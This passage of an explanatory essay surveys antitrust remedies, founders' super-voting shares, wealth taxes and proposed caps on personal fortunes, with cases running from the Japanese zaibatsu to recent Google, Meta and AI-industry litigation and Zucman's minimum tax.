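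Microsoft had a dominant founder, Bill Gates. In 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that the company had illegally protected the monopoly of its Windows operating system, mainly by obstructing the web browser Netscape. He ordered Microsoft to split into one company for Windows and another for everything else. Any insider with more than 5 per cent of the shares, above all Gates, could keep stock in only one of the two companies.

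In 2001 an appeals court unanimously agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the break-up order, because Jackson had held no proper hearing on remedies and had not explained why a split was needed. It also removed him from the case for giving secret interviews to journalists while it was under way. The new Bush administration then settled for a conduct remedy instead of a split, requiring Microsoft to share technical information and let computer makers promote rival software. The decree ran until 2011. It may have kept Microsoft from crushing young companies such as Google, but the internet was also changing the market in ways Microsoft could not control.

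### Japan's zaibatsu

The most serious attempt to limit owners through antitrust took place in Japan after its defeat in 1945. The zaibatsu were groups of companies, each controlled by a family through a holding company it owned. The holding company controlled banks, mines, factories and trading firms, which in turn controlled other companies. The largest zaibatsu were Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda. According to Eleanor Hadley, an American economist who worked on the occupation's policy, these four held about a quarter of the capital of all Japanese companies at the end of the war, and about half of the capital in finance.

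The American occupation authorities thought the zaibatsu had supported Japan's wars and would prevent democracy from taking root, so they set out to remove the families that controlled them. A government commission took the shares held by 83 holding companies and by 56 members of ten families. The families received bonds that they could not sell for ten years, and inflation soon destroyed most of the bonds' value. A one-off property tax took up to 90 per cent of the largest fortunes. The family members had to resign from their companies. A separate purge forced out more than a thousand senior executives, and a 1948 law kept some of the families' relatives and close associates from returning.

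The commission and other agencies sold the shares to the public, giving employees the first chance to buy. The sales covered about two fifths of all corporate stock in Japan, and by 1949 individuals held almost 70 per cent of listed shares. The two largest trading companies, Mitsui's and Mitsubishi's, each had to dissolve into more than a hundred small firms, with limits on how many former colleagues could work together.

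The next stage was to split up large companies, regardless of who owned them. Under a law of December 1947, the authorities listed 325 companies for possible break-up. By then American officials were more worried about communism than about Japanese industry, and critics in Washington complained that the programme was delaying recovery at the taxpayer's expense. A review board sent from the United States cleared almost all of the companies, and only 18 had to split or sell anything. The occupation never broke up the big banks.

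The groups began to re-form once the occupation ended in 1952. That year a speculator bought a large stake in a Mitsubishi property company, and other Mitsubishi firms had to buy him out. Many companies then protected themselves by holding one another's shares, which the government made easier in 1953. Mitsubishi's trading company reassembled in 1954 and Mitsui's in 1959. Within each group, the company presidents met regularly over lunch, and the group's bank lent to its members.

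But the families did not regain control. Salaried managers ran the new groups, and no single person could give orders to a whole group as a family's holding company once had. The occupation had separated the families from the companies more thoroughly than it had separated the companies from each other. In the Standard Oil case, by contrast, the court separated the companies but let the owners keep everything they had.

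This result is weak evidence of what an ordinary government could do. A foreign army ruled Japan, and the families had no court to appeal to and no politicians they could safely bribe. The war had also already ruined many of the rich. Chiaki Moriguchi and Emmanuel Saez found from tax records that the income share of the top 1 per cent fell from about 20 per cent in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945, before the programme began. The reforms probably helped to keep that share low afterwards. They were also harsh, because they punished people for belonging to a family, without requiring proof that each person had done anything wrong.

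### Google, Meta and the refusal to split

Recent American cases have turned out like Microsoft's. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, partly by paying Apple and others billions of dollars a year to make it the default search engine. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He let Google keep paying for default placement.

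Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that the enforcers wanted the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes a group of states arguing that without a ban on such payments Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it won by competing on the merits. The two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

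They are also arguing over the existing order, as parties to a conduct remedy usually do. Google has accused the government of demanding measures beyond what Mehta had in mind, as Law360 reported in *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

The second Google case concerns advertisements on other companies' websites. Publishers use a Google program called DFP to manage their advertising space and a Google exchange called AdX to auction it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had monopolised the markets for both kinds of product and illegally tied the two together. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, to publish the part of DFP that picks the winning bid, and to sell the rest of DFP if that was not enough. Brinkema rejected all three proposals on 2 September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*).

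Google must instead make both products work with rival systems, including the open-source software Prebid, and must stop steering advertisers' bids towards its own exchange. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief" and said it was still considering its options. Montoya (2026) is more critical in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. The order will last six years, not the fifteen the government wanted, and it contains almost none of the protections against retaliation that the government requested.

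Brinkema kept Google whole, reasoning that a split would be complicated, that data-sharing could achieve the same result, and that the government had not lined up a buyer. Montoya objects that possible buyers did testify, and that no serious buyer commits itself before inspecting the business. The objection is fair, and if other judges expect a buyer to be lined up in advance, few forced sales will happen. Montoya also points out that Google had replaced old tactics with new ones whenever customers complained, which is a reason to doubt that rules about conduct will hold. The judges in both cases also mentioned AI as a possible source of new competition. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now found Google guilty and left it with its weapons. He works for an institute that supported the government in both cases.

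Meta won its case outright. The FTC sued in 2020 to undo the company's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, arguing that Meta monopolised "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove a current monopoly, not just a past one, and that TikTok and YouTube now competed in the same market. TikTok was much smaller when the case began, and a slow case helps the defendant if the FTC must prove that the monopoly still exists.

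The FTC was still asking an appeals court to revive the case in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes Meta's response that friends' posts make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's. These figures support Boasberg's view of the market today, but Meta itself decides what appears in those feeds.

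According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, all three attempts to break up a major technology company have failed, and monopoly trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

### Europe's rules for gatekeepers

The European Union has tried to avoid such long trials. Its Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for a few very large companies (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Markets Act*). A company is presumed to be a "gatekeeper" if it has, among other things, a market value of at least €75 billion and a service with 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission does not have to prove that the company has a monopoly. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above competitors' and must let users install other companies' app stores. The Act is closer to a limit on size than American antitrust law is, because size alone brings a company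 under the rules, but gatekeepers may keep growing.

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search and for restricting developers in its app store (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). That is roughly what Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in every day. Like the Venetian fines for forbidden clothes, a fine of that size can become a cost of doing business. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue and, after repeated violations, even a forced sale. The Commission may have shown restraint partly because the United States was threatening trade retaliation (Euronews, 2026, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*).

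Under its ordinary competition law, the Commission has also taken a tougher position than Brinkema on advertising. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reported that the Commission considers the sale of part of Google's services the only real remedy for the same conduct. As of September 2026, it had not ordered a sale.

### A lawsuit against slowing down

Antitrust can also stop powerful companies from limiting themselves. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would give paying customers a worse product (Fortune, *Lawsuit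 claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

The subscribers first have to show that the companies made an agreement, which four executives endorsing the same idea in public does not necessarily prove. Even if they did agree, good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down engineers' rule against bidding against each other on price, and refused to consider the argument that cheap engineering is dangerous. Amodei had seen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. The companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

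An agreement among the leading companies could make AI safer, but it could also protect them from competitors trying to catch up. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption, which would leave the decision to public officials.

### What antitrust has achieved

The Sherman Act has lasted for 136 years with its main clauses almost unchanged, partly because the wording is vague enough for each generation of judges to interpret it according to their own economic views. The Act has changed how companies behave, though not always as Congress hoped. It was clearer about agreements between companies than about mergers, and some owners found that merging with a competitor was legally safer than fixing prices together. This contributed to a wave of large consolidations in which more than 1,800 American firms disappeared in the decade around 1900.

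AT&T is the best evidence that a break-up can make a market more competitive, but other antitrust cases were expensive failures. The government sued the computer company IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, by which time the industry had changed. Supporters of the case argue that IBM behaved more cautiously during it, which gave young software companies room to grow. They may be right, but nobody can observe how IBM would have acted without the lawsuit.

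American antitrust is a weak limit on individuals, because the owner of a broken-up company keeps shares in the pieces or the proceeds of their sale. Only the Japanese programme and Jackson's abandoned order dealt with owners directly. A break-up can still reduce an owner's power indirectly, if competition lowers his profits or if suppliers and politicians no longer depend on a single company. Rising demand for oil outweighed any such loss for Rockefeller.

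### Founders' special shares

At most companies a founder's control weakens as he sells shares to raise money. Many technology founders have avoided this by keeping a special class of shares with more votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but casts about 61 per cent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. If a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company, all of it in shares with *k* votes, and everyone else has one vote per share, his share of the votes is

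*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, he can own 13 per cent of the company and have about 60 per cent of the votes. He keeps a majority as long as he owns more than about 9.1 per cent, and the other shareholders cannot remove him however badly he does. At Meta they have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and Zuckerberg's votes have defeated the proposal each time. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet.

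These shares make a break-up even less of a limit on the founder. If a court split Meta as the Supreme Court split Standard Oil, and gave each shareholder the same kind of shares in a new Instagram company, Zuckerberg would control both companies with about 60 per cent of the votes in each. Rockefeller had only a quarter of the votes, so he needed allies. If the court instead made Meta sell Instagram to an unrelated buyer for $200 billion, Zuckerberg would lose control of Instagram but would still control Meta, including the money from the sale.

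A court that wanted to limit the founder's power could copy Jackson's order and make him choose one company, or it could let the new company issue only ordinary shares. It would have to show that the law allows this, because American judges fit remedies to the harm to competition, not to a shareholder's power.

Stock exchanges and legislatures could act without a lawsuit. For decades the New York Stock Exchange refused to list most companies whose shares had unequal voting rights, but it gave way in the 1980s when companies threatened to move to exchanges that allowed such shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission then tried to impose a common rule, which a court struck down in 1990. Some investors now want a founder's extra-vote shares to become ordinary shares after a set period unless the other shareholders vote to keep the extra votes.

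Founders reply that special voting rights let them pursue long projects without fear of impatient investors, and that everyone who bought the shares knew the terms. That is a good answer to shareholders who have lost money, but not to competitors, employees or users, who never agreed to those terms. A time limit on these rights would also remove only a founder's control of the company, without reducing his wealth.

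## Wealth taxes: design, avoidance and repeal

An annual wealth tax on a founder's shares would make him poorer, and it might also weaken his control of the company if he had to sell shares to pay it. Most governments that adopted such a tax wanted revenue or a fairer tax system, and limiting the power of the rich was at most an additional aim.

### What the tax takes

The taxpayer adds up his assets on a fixed date, subtracts his debts and anything exempt, and pays a percentage of whatever exceeds a threshold. Under a 1 per cent tax on wealth above €1 million, someone with €2 million pays €10,000, or 0.5 per cent of his wealth, while someone with €100 million pays €990,000, or 0.99 per cent.

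A wealth tax is charged on the value of assets, regardless of what they earn. Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* that a tax of 2.2 per cent takes half the return on an asset that earns 4.4 per cent. The same tax takes the whole return on savings that earn 2.2 per cent, but only about a fifth of the return on an investment that earns 10 per cent. Richer people tend to earn higher returns, so a flat rate tends to take a smaller share of what their wealth earns.

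An unspent fortune earning 7 per cent a year doubles in about 10 years, or in about 15 if it is subject to a 2 per cent annual wealth tax. Over 30 years, $1 billion would grow to $7.6 billion without the tax and $4.2 billion with it. Holding the fortune level would take a tax of about 6.5 per cent, far above the rates governments have usually charged.

A rich person's power also depends on how much everyone else has. If other people's wealth grows by 4 per cent a year, a fortune that earns 7 per cent and pays a 2 per cent wealth tax still grows faster than theirs. A tax of about 2.8 per cent would make them grow at the same rate.

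### Finding out what a fortune is worth

Family companies are harder to value than listed shares because they have no market price and may not be sold for generations. *Net wealth tax design issues*, part of a 2018 OECD survey, describes several ways of valuing them. France combined estimates based on a company's assets and its profits. Spain used the net assets in the company's last audited accounts, or a harsher formula if there was no satisfactory audit.

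Suppose a Spanish software company has net assets of €10 million in its accounts and makes a profit of €20 million a year. A buyer might pay €300 million for it, mostly for its customers and expected profits. If an auditor has approved the accounts, the owner pays tax on €10 million. Otherwise, a harsher formula applies, which includes a valuation at five times average profits, or €100 million in this case.

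Athens avoided official valuations by letting rich men challenge one another. The city required its wealthiest residents to pay for public services, such as equipping a warship for a year or training a chorus for a festival. Under a procedure called *antidosis*, a man assigned one of these services could name someone he thought was richer and challenge him either to take it over or to exchange estates. If the other man refused both, each swore to an inventory of his property, and a jury decided who should pay.

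The offer to exchange discouraged false claims. If a man with 10 talents of silver challenged a man who had only 6, the poorer man could accept and gain 4 talents. A challenged man with 15 talents would lose 5 by exchanging, so he would do better to pay for the warship, which cost roughly one talent. Historians disagree about whether Athenians ever completed an exchange, but the threat of one could be enough to keep men honest.

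The Athenian property exchange (antidosis) worked less well when a man could hide what he owned. Neighbours could see a farm but not cash or loans. In *Against Phaenippus*, a speech from the fourth century BC, the speaker accuses his opponent of carrying off grain from sealed storerooms and inventing debts. An exchange would also work badly for modern founders, since a company may be worth much more under the person who built it than under a challenger.

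### Exemptions, trusts and income caps

Wealth taxes are often lighter for business owners than for other rich people. Legislators worry that an owner whose wealth is tied up in a company will have to drain it of cash or sell it to pay the tax. France and Sweden exempted business owners with at least a quarter of a company's shares, under certain conditions, while an investor with a small stake in a large listed company had to pay. Such exemptions are backwards if the aim is to limit power, because a large stake gives its owner control.

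In 1994 Spain began to exempt shares from its wealth tax if their owner managed the company, held at least 15 per cent of it and earned most of their working income there. The economists Facundo Alvaredo and Emmanuel Saez found that wealthy owners reorganised their businesses to qualify, which steadily reduced the wealth that Spain could tax. In 2003 the government lowered the required stake to 5 per cent.

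Other exemptions matter more to the middle class. Most countries exempt pensions, and many tax homes lightly. In 2017 Norway counted a main residence at a quarter of its market value. Such relief encourages people to borrow. If someone with €10 million in taxable shares borrows €5 million to buy exempt paintings and can deduct the debt, his taxable wealth falls to €5 million although he is no poorer. Several countries therefore refused to let taxpayers deduct debts used to buy exempt assets.

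A rich person can also put property into a trust, where trustees legally own it for someone else's benefit and can serve as lawful nominees. Since 2011 France has treated such property as still belonging to the person who set up the trust. Most countries also tax a married couple and their dependent children together. Like India's family-based land ceilings, this prevents the simplest way of dividing a fortune.

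Caps on the total tax bill create another loophole. France limited a household's combined taxes to 75 per cent of its income, to protect people who had valuable property but little cash. A family that owed €1.4 million in wealth tax could leave its profits inside a holding company, report an income of only €200,000, and pay just €150,000 in combined taxes. Spain had a similar cap but required everyone to pay at least a fifth of the wealth tax they owed before the cap.

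### Twelve countries, then four

Swiss cantons were taxing wealth by the eighteenth century. Norway introduced a national wealth tax in 1892, Denmark in 1903 and Sweden in 1911. The OECD counted twelve member countries with such taxes in 1990. Austria abolished its tax in 1994, Denmark and Germany in 1997, the Netherlands in 2001, Finland, Iceland and Luxembourg in 2006, and Sweden in 2007. In 2017 only France, Norway, Spain and Switzerland still had one, and France replaced its tax with one on real estate the following year.

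Governments that repealed wealth taxes said that capital could move abroad more easily, and that the taxes cost a lot to run and raised little. In eight large rich economies, household wealth rose by almost 80 per cent relative to national income between 1970 and 2010, yet in most countries with a wealth tax the revenue stayed flat or fell. Exemptions and outdated property values were part of the reason. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1995 that it was unfair to tax land on decades-old values while taxing shares at current prices. Parliament didn't fix the valuations, so the government stopped collecting the tax.

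These problems don't fully explain the repeals, because governments were also cutting other taxes on the rich. The average top rate of income tax in OECD countries fell from 65.7 per cent in 1981 to 41.4 per cent in 2008. The wealth tax was also popular in France, where polls consistently showed majority support for it.

The three national systems that survived differ considerably. The table gives thresholds for a single person in 2017 and each tax's share of total tax revenue in 2018.

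| Country | Threshold | Top rate | Share of tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | About €68,000 in Zurich | 0.13 to 1.0%, by canton (2012) | 3.9% |
| Norway | About €158,000 | 0.85% (2017) | 1.2% |
| Spain | €700,000 | 2.5% nationally (2017) | 0.5% |

Switzerland raises the most revenue, although its rates are low, because so many people pay. In the canton of Bern, 30 per cent of taxpayers owed wealth tax between 2001 and 2011. The Swiss also pay no tax on most private capital gains, which makes the wealth tax easier to accept. The Swiss tax is the best designed of the three for raising revenue, but it works more like a general property tax than a limit on the very rich.

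Norway has kept its wealth tax for more than 130 years, despite repeated arguments over whether it drives business owners abroad. Spain reduced everyone's bill to zero in 2008, then brought the tax back in 2011 when it needed money after the financial crisis. Regions could grant their own relief, and Madrid cut its residents' bills to zero again. In 2022 the national government responded with a separate tax on fortunes above €3 million and let people deduct any wealth tax they had paid to their region, so Madrid's relief no longer saved its richest residents money.

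### How taxpayers respond

*Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022), the main Swiss study, compares cantons from 2003 to 2015. It found that cutting the tax rate by one percentage point raised reported wealth by about 43 per cent within six years. Most Swiss rates are below 1 per cent, so a cut that large would usually abolish the tax. On this estimate, lowering a canton's rate from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent would raise reported wealth by about 4 per cent and reduce revenue by about 17 per cent.

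To find out where the extra wealth came from, they compared tax records in two cantons. Lucerne halved its rate in 2009, while Bern cut its rate by only about 14 per cent after narrowly deciding against a larger reform. The response in Lucerne was unusually strong. It broke down as follows:

- up to 6 per cent came from extra saving, including the tax that people no longer had to pay
- 24 per cent came from taxpayers moving
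- 21 per cent came from rising house prices
- 49 per cent came from changes in the financial assets of people who stayed.

Swiss banks don't report their customers' holdings to the tax office, so taxpayers declare their own. Brülhart and colleagues conclude that much of the otherwise unexplained rise in reported wealth after a wealth tax cut was probably money that people had previously hidden. Nobody observed the hidden accounts, so they inferred this by ruling out other explanations. Earnings didn't respond to the tax cut, and saving alone could hardly have increased wealth so much so quickly. Many people also reported wealth just below the tax threshold.

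Denmark offers a better test of how a wealth tax affects saving, because banks and other institutions reported most assets directly. Until the late 1980s it taxed wealth at 2.2 per cent, one of the highest rates in the world. From 1989 it cut the rate to 1 per cent and doubled the threshold for married couples. Jakobsen and colleagues compared couples who no longer owed the tax with single people of similar wealth. After eight years, the couples' taxable wealth was about 19 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

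The study used a cap on total taxes to estimate how the very rich responded. People already at the cap owed no tax on an additional krone of wealth, so the lower rate hardly changed their incentive to save. Compared with them, rich people below the cap had about 31 per cent more taxable wealth after eight years. Only about a fifth of that gain came automatically from paying less tax. A model fitted to these results predicts a difference of 65 per cent after 30 years, though no one has observed it. The records also can't fully separate saving from avoidance, because owners still reported their private companies and foreign assets themselves.

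Brülhart and colleagues made the results of several studies comparable by expressing each as the rise in reported wealth for a one-percentage-point cut in the wealth tax rate.

| Place | Who paid the tax | Years | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | People with more than €17,000 | 4 | 14% |
| Denmark | Richest 1% | 8 | 25% |
| Catalonia, Spain | Richest 1% | 4 | 32% |
| Switzerland | Richest 34% | 5 | 43% |

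A Swedish study that measured only how many people clustered just below the tax threshold found a response of 0.3 per cent. This method detects people who adjust their declarations to avoid the tax, but misses those who save less over many years or whose fortunes are far above the threshold.

The economist Marius Ring found that some people in Norway saved slightly more when they faced a wealth tax. He compared similar households whose tax bills differed because of how officials valued their homes. Someone who wants a fixed sum for retirement has to save more if the government taxes those savings each year. The evidence on real saving is therefore mixed, and weaker than the evidence that people change what they report.

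### Wealth hidden abroad

Random audits rarely find offshore accounts, so Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman used leaked data in *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019). They matched Scandinavian tax records to customers of HSBC's Swiss bank and to people named in the Panama Papers, which were leaked from the law firm Mossack Fonseca. Nearly all the offshore wealth belonged to the richest 1 per cent, and most of it to the richest 0.1 per cent. They estimated that the richest 0.01 per cent evaded about a quarter of the taxes they owed.

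That estimate assumes the customers of one bank resemble other people with money offshore. The leaks also date from before most governments began exchanging bank information automatically, which has made secret accounts much riskier. The exchange covers financial accounts better than houses, so some evaders may have bought property abroad instead. But a government that introduced a wealth tax today would know much more about foreign accounts than Sweden or Denmark did when they taxed wealth.

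### Leaving the country

People can move between Swiss cantons without changing jobs, so the Swiss results probably overstate how many people would leave a country. In *Taxing Top Wealth*, Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2025) found that wealthy people became about 30 per cent less likely to leave Sweden after it unexpectedly repealed its wealth tax. But few had been leaving before the repeal, so a tax one percentage point higher would reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2 per cent in the long run. Two Danish reforms gave similar results.

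When a business owner left Sweden, employment in his companies fell by a third on average, mostly because some of them closed. Other Swedish firms absorbed 45 per cent of the closed companies, and most employees suffered little lasting loss. The departures caused by a one-point tax rise would reduce total employment by only 0.02 per cent.

Recent figures from Norway look more alarming. Blandhol's *Curbing Tax Flight?* (2025) found that the share of affected households leaving each year rose from 0.2 per cent to more than 2 per cent after Norway raised its top rate. About 40 per cent of those who left owned firms, whose revenues then fell by 12.6 per cent compared with firms whose owners stayed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Swedish study, since some of them may have brought forward a move they were already planning. The loss of tax revenue also depends on who leaves, because one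 billionaire can owe as much as thousands of ordinary taxpayers.

*Taxing Top Wealth* estimates that for every extra dollar a higher wealth tax would raise if nobody responded, a government loses 22 cents to migration and 54 cents to changes in saving, investment, avoidance and evasion. If the two losses can be added together, the government keeps about 24 cents, much less than a calculation based on a list of the country's richest people would suggest.

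### France and the two per cent minimum

Zucman has proposed a tax meant to avoid many of these problems. In the French version, anyone with more than €100 million would pay at least 2 per cent of their wealth in tax each year. Someone with €1 billion who already paid €5 million in income and other taxes would owe another €15 million. The high threshold spares the middle class, and the tax covers business assets. Zucman estimated that it would raise about €20 billion a year, while critics expected far less once owners responded.

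The National Assembly passed the minimum tax in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it that June. The Assembly voted it down in October 2025 and again on 16 October 2026. Boursorama's *Budget : la taxe Zucman enflamme les débats à l'Assemblée* (2026) described the 2026 debate as held with the presidential election already in view. On 4 November the Assembly rejected the entire revenue side of the 2027 budget by 458 votes to none (Chauvin, 2026, *Rejet historique à l'Assemblée*). On 24 November the Senate's right and centre majority rejected both the minimum tax and a proposal to restore the old wealth tax (Jacquot, 2026, *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman*).

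Opponents' strongest argument concerns founders whose companies are valuable but not yet profitable. A founder with €1 billion in shares of a company that pays no dividend would have to sell shares or borrow to pay €20 million in tax every year. Supporters reply that founders could pay in shares. That would solve the cash problem, but it would gradually make the state a part-owner of private companies, and officials would still have to value the shares.

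### California's vote

California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-off tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of residents with more than $1 billion, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). The health workers' union behind it expected the tax to raise $100 billion for healthcare and education. In June 2026 the union offered to lower the rate to 2 per cent, but Governor Gavin Newsom still refused to support the measure.

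Voters rejected the tax in November by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent (Hwang (2026), *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing people's financial assets in future. Billionaires had put that measure on the ballot to counter the tax (Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). State legislators can't override the ban, so the union, which plans to try again in 2028, would need voters to reverse it.

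The $378 million was less than 0.4 per cent of the tax that the union hoped to collect. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reported a lower figure, $333 million, raised by one opposing committee, and said that opponents outspent supporters by ten to one. Money may not have decided the result, because Newsom and other prominent Democrats also opposed the tax, and many voters had reason to worry that rich taxpayers would leave. But the campaign shows why large fortunes are hard to tax by popular vote, since the people who would pay can afford to spend hundreds of millions of dollars opposing the proposal.

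Even if it had passed, the one-time 5 per cent tax would have done little to limit anyone's power, because a fortune earning 7 per cent a year would have made up the loss in about nine months.

### Acting together

Moving abroad would save the rich less tax if many countries charged the same minimum. In a 2024 report for Brazil, which then chaired the G20 group of large economies, Zucman proposed that the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires pay a minimum annual tax of 2 per cent of their wealth. The G20's leaders agreed that November to cooperate so that the very rich are "effectively taxed", but they set no rate and made no binding commitment. Talks on a United Nations tax convention also cover the taxation of rich individuals. The United States, which has more billionaires than any other country, withdrew from those talks in February 2025.

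A country can partly protect itself against people leaving to avoid tax, even without a treaty. It can keep taxing people for several years after they leave, or tax the gain on their shares when they go, as Norway does. These rules reduce the tax savings from leaving, but they may also discourage founders from settling there. That loss is hard to measure because founders who never come don't appear in the country's tax records.

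### Revenue and power

Wealth taxes have lasted in Switzerland and Norway but in few other countries. They have changed behaviour, though much of the change has been in what people declare. They have raised modest revenue, ranging in 2016 from 0.2 per cent of GDP in Spain to 1 per cent in Switzerland. The harm to the wider economy also seems modest, at least in Scandinavia, but the taxes are expensive to run. Relief for business owners has often left people with smaller fortunes paying a higher share of their wealth.

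A wealth tax can limit power even if it fails to raise much revenue. If rich people respond by saving less and spending more on houses and travel, the government collects less, but their fortunes end up smaller. Those who hide their shares still own them, and those who move abroad may keep control of companies at home. For example, the industrialist Kjell Inge Røkke moved from Norway to Switzerland in 2022 and kept his majority stake in Aker, a large Norwegian investment company.

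Organisations can also hold power on behalf of a family that personally owns much less. The Wallenbergs remained Sweden's leading industrial family through almost a century of wealth taxation. Their foundations hold shares with extra votes in the family's investment company, which has large stakes in many of the country's biggest firms.

Without exemptions, an annual tax could still gradually reduce a founder's control. A founder in Mark Zuckerberg's position has 13 per cent of the company and about 60 per cent of the votes. If he sold 2 per cent of his remaining shares every year to pay the tax, and they became ordinary shares when sold, he would lose his voting majority after about 18 years. He would not have to sell any shares if the company paid him enough in dividends to cover the tax.

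## The case for and against a ceiling on personal wealth

An annual wealth tax of 2 per cent slows the growth of most large fortunes. A wealth cap would stop them from growing past a fixed sum by taking everything above it. In the 1930s and 1940s, two American politicians asked Congress for similar limits, one on fortunes and the other on incomes.

### Huey Long and Franklin Roosevelt

In March 1933, during the Depression, Senator Huey Long of Louisiana proposed seizing all personal wealth above $100 million and all annual income above $1 million. The bills failed (Teaching American History, *Statement on the Share Our Wealth Society*, 1935). In *Every Man a King*, a radio address in February 1934, Long lowered the limit on fortunes to $50 million and said it might have to fall to $10 million. The money would guarantee every family at least $5,000, a third of the average.

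Judging by Long's own figures, a $50 million cap would probably have raised far less than was needed to bring every family up to $5,000. He put the country's wealth at $400 billion and believed that 4 per cent of the people owned 85 per cent of it. That left $60 billion for the other 96 per cent, about 25.6 million families, and bringing them all up to $5,000 would have taken at least another $68 billion. He also claimed that about ten men dominated the economy. If each had been worth $1 billion, the cap would have raised $9.5 billion from them, about a seventh of the sum required, and few other Americans were anywhere near as rich.

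In *Huey Long's Senate Speeches*, Long promised not to break up big companies, saying that a thousand or ten thousand people could share what one man had been taking. By his own count, Senate support for his measures grew from about six votes to nearly twenty, out of 96. His movement claimed 7.5 million members by 1935, and he was preparing to run for president when an assassin killed him that September. A wealth cap would hardly have limited Long himself. He kept running Louisiana from Washington through a governor who took his orders, and that power came more from jobs and votes than from a private fortune.

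In 1942, Roosevelt asked Congress to ensure that no citizen had more than $25,000 a year after tax during the war, roughly half a million dollars in today's money (*President Franklin D. Roosevelt's Message to Congress*). He wanted to hold down prices and share the burden of the war, and did not propose to limit existing fortunes. Congress did not pass the tax, but that October it gave him power over wages and salaries to fight inflation. He used it to stop employers from paying anyone more than $67,200, which left about $25,000 after tax. The order did not cover dividends, interest or rent, so it limited a hired executive's income but not that of an heir who lived on his shares.

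According to a February 1943 press report, *Incomes in U.S.A*, Roosevelt offered to withdraw the order if Congress taxed all income above $25,000 at 100 per cent, or at least at rates rising from 50 to 90 per cent. Congress instead attached a repeal to a bill raising the federal debt limit, which the Treasury needed passed before a large sale of war bonds. Roosevelt let the bill become law without his signature that April. The *Public Debt Act of 1943* backdated the repeal to 2 October 1942, before the salary limit existed.

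Roosevelt (1943), in *Statement Criticizing Legislative Riders*, estimated that only two or three thousand people had been earning more than $67,200. He complained that Congress would draft a man for $600 a year but would not cut the salary of anyone who stayed at home. Congress did raise income tax. According to the Tax Policy Center's *A Brief History of the Top Tax Rate*, the top rate reached 94 per cent in 1945 on incomes above $200,000. At that rate, someone who earned an extra $1 million kept $60,000 of it.

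### Robeyns's two arguments

The best-known modern case for a cap is limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more than some upper limit of wealth. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht University, named it. *What, if Anything, is Wrong with Extreme Wealth?* (Robeyns, 2019) offers two main arguments for it.

The democratic argument for a ceiling is that great wealth undermines political equality. Rich people fund parties and candidates, who then owe them favours, and candidates without rich supporters may never reach the ballot. The rich can also buy newspapers, hire lobbyists and fund think tanks. Owners of large firms can threaten to move production abroad if a government passes stricter pollution rules. The rich are also more willing to spend on politics, because $100 that a poor family needs for groceries makes no difference to how a billionaire lives.

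Her other argument is about unmet needs. Above some level, which Robeyns calls the riches line, more money no longer helps a person flourish. She calls anything above the line surplus money and thinks its owner has no good reason to keep it while other people are destitute or governments lack the money to deal with climate change. The argument applies whether the owner earned the money, inherited it or obtained it through a cartel, but it holds only while such needs exist.

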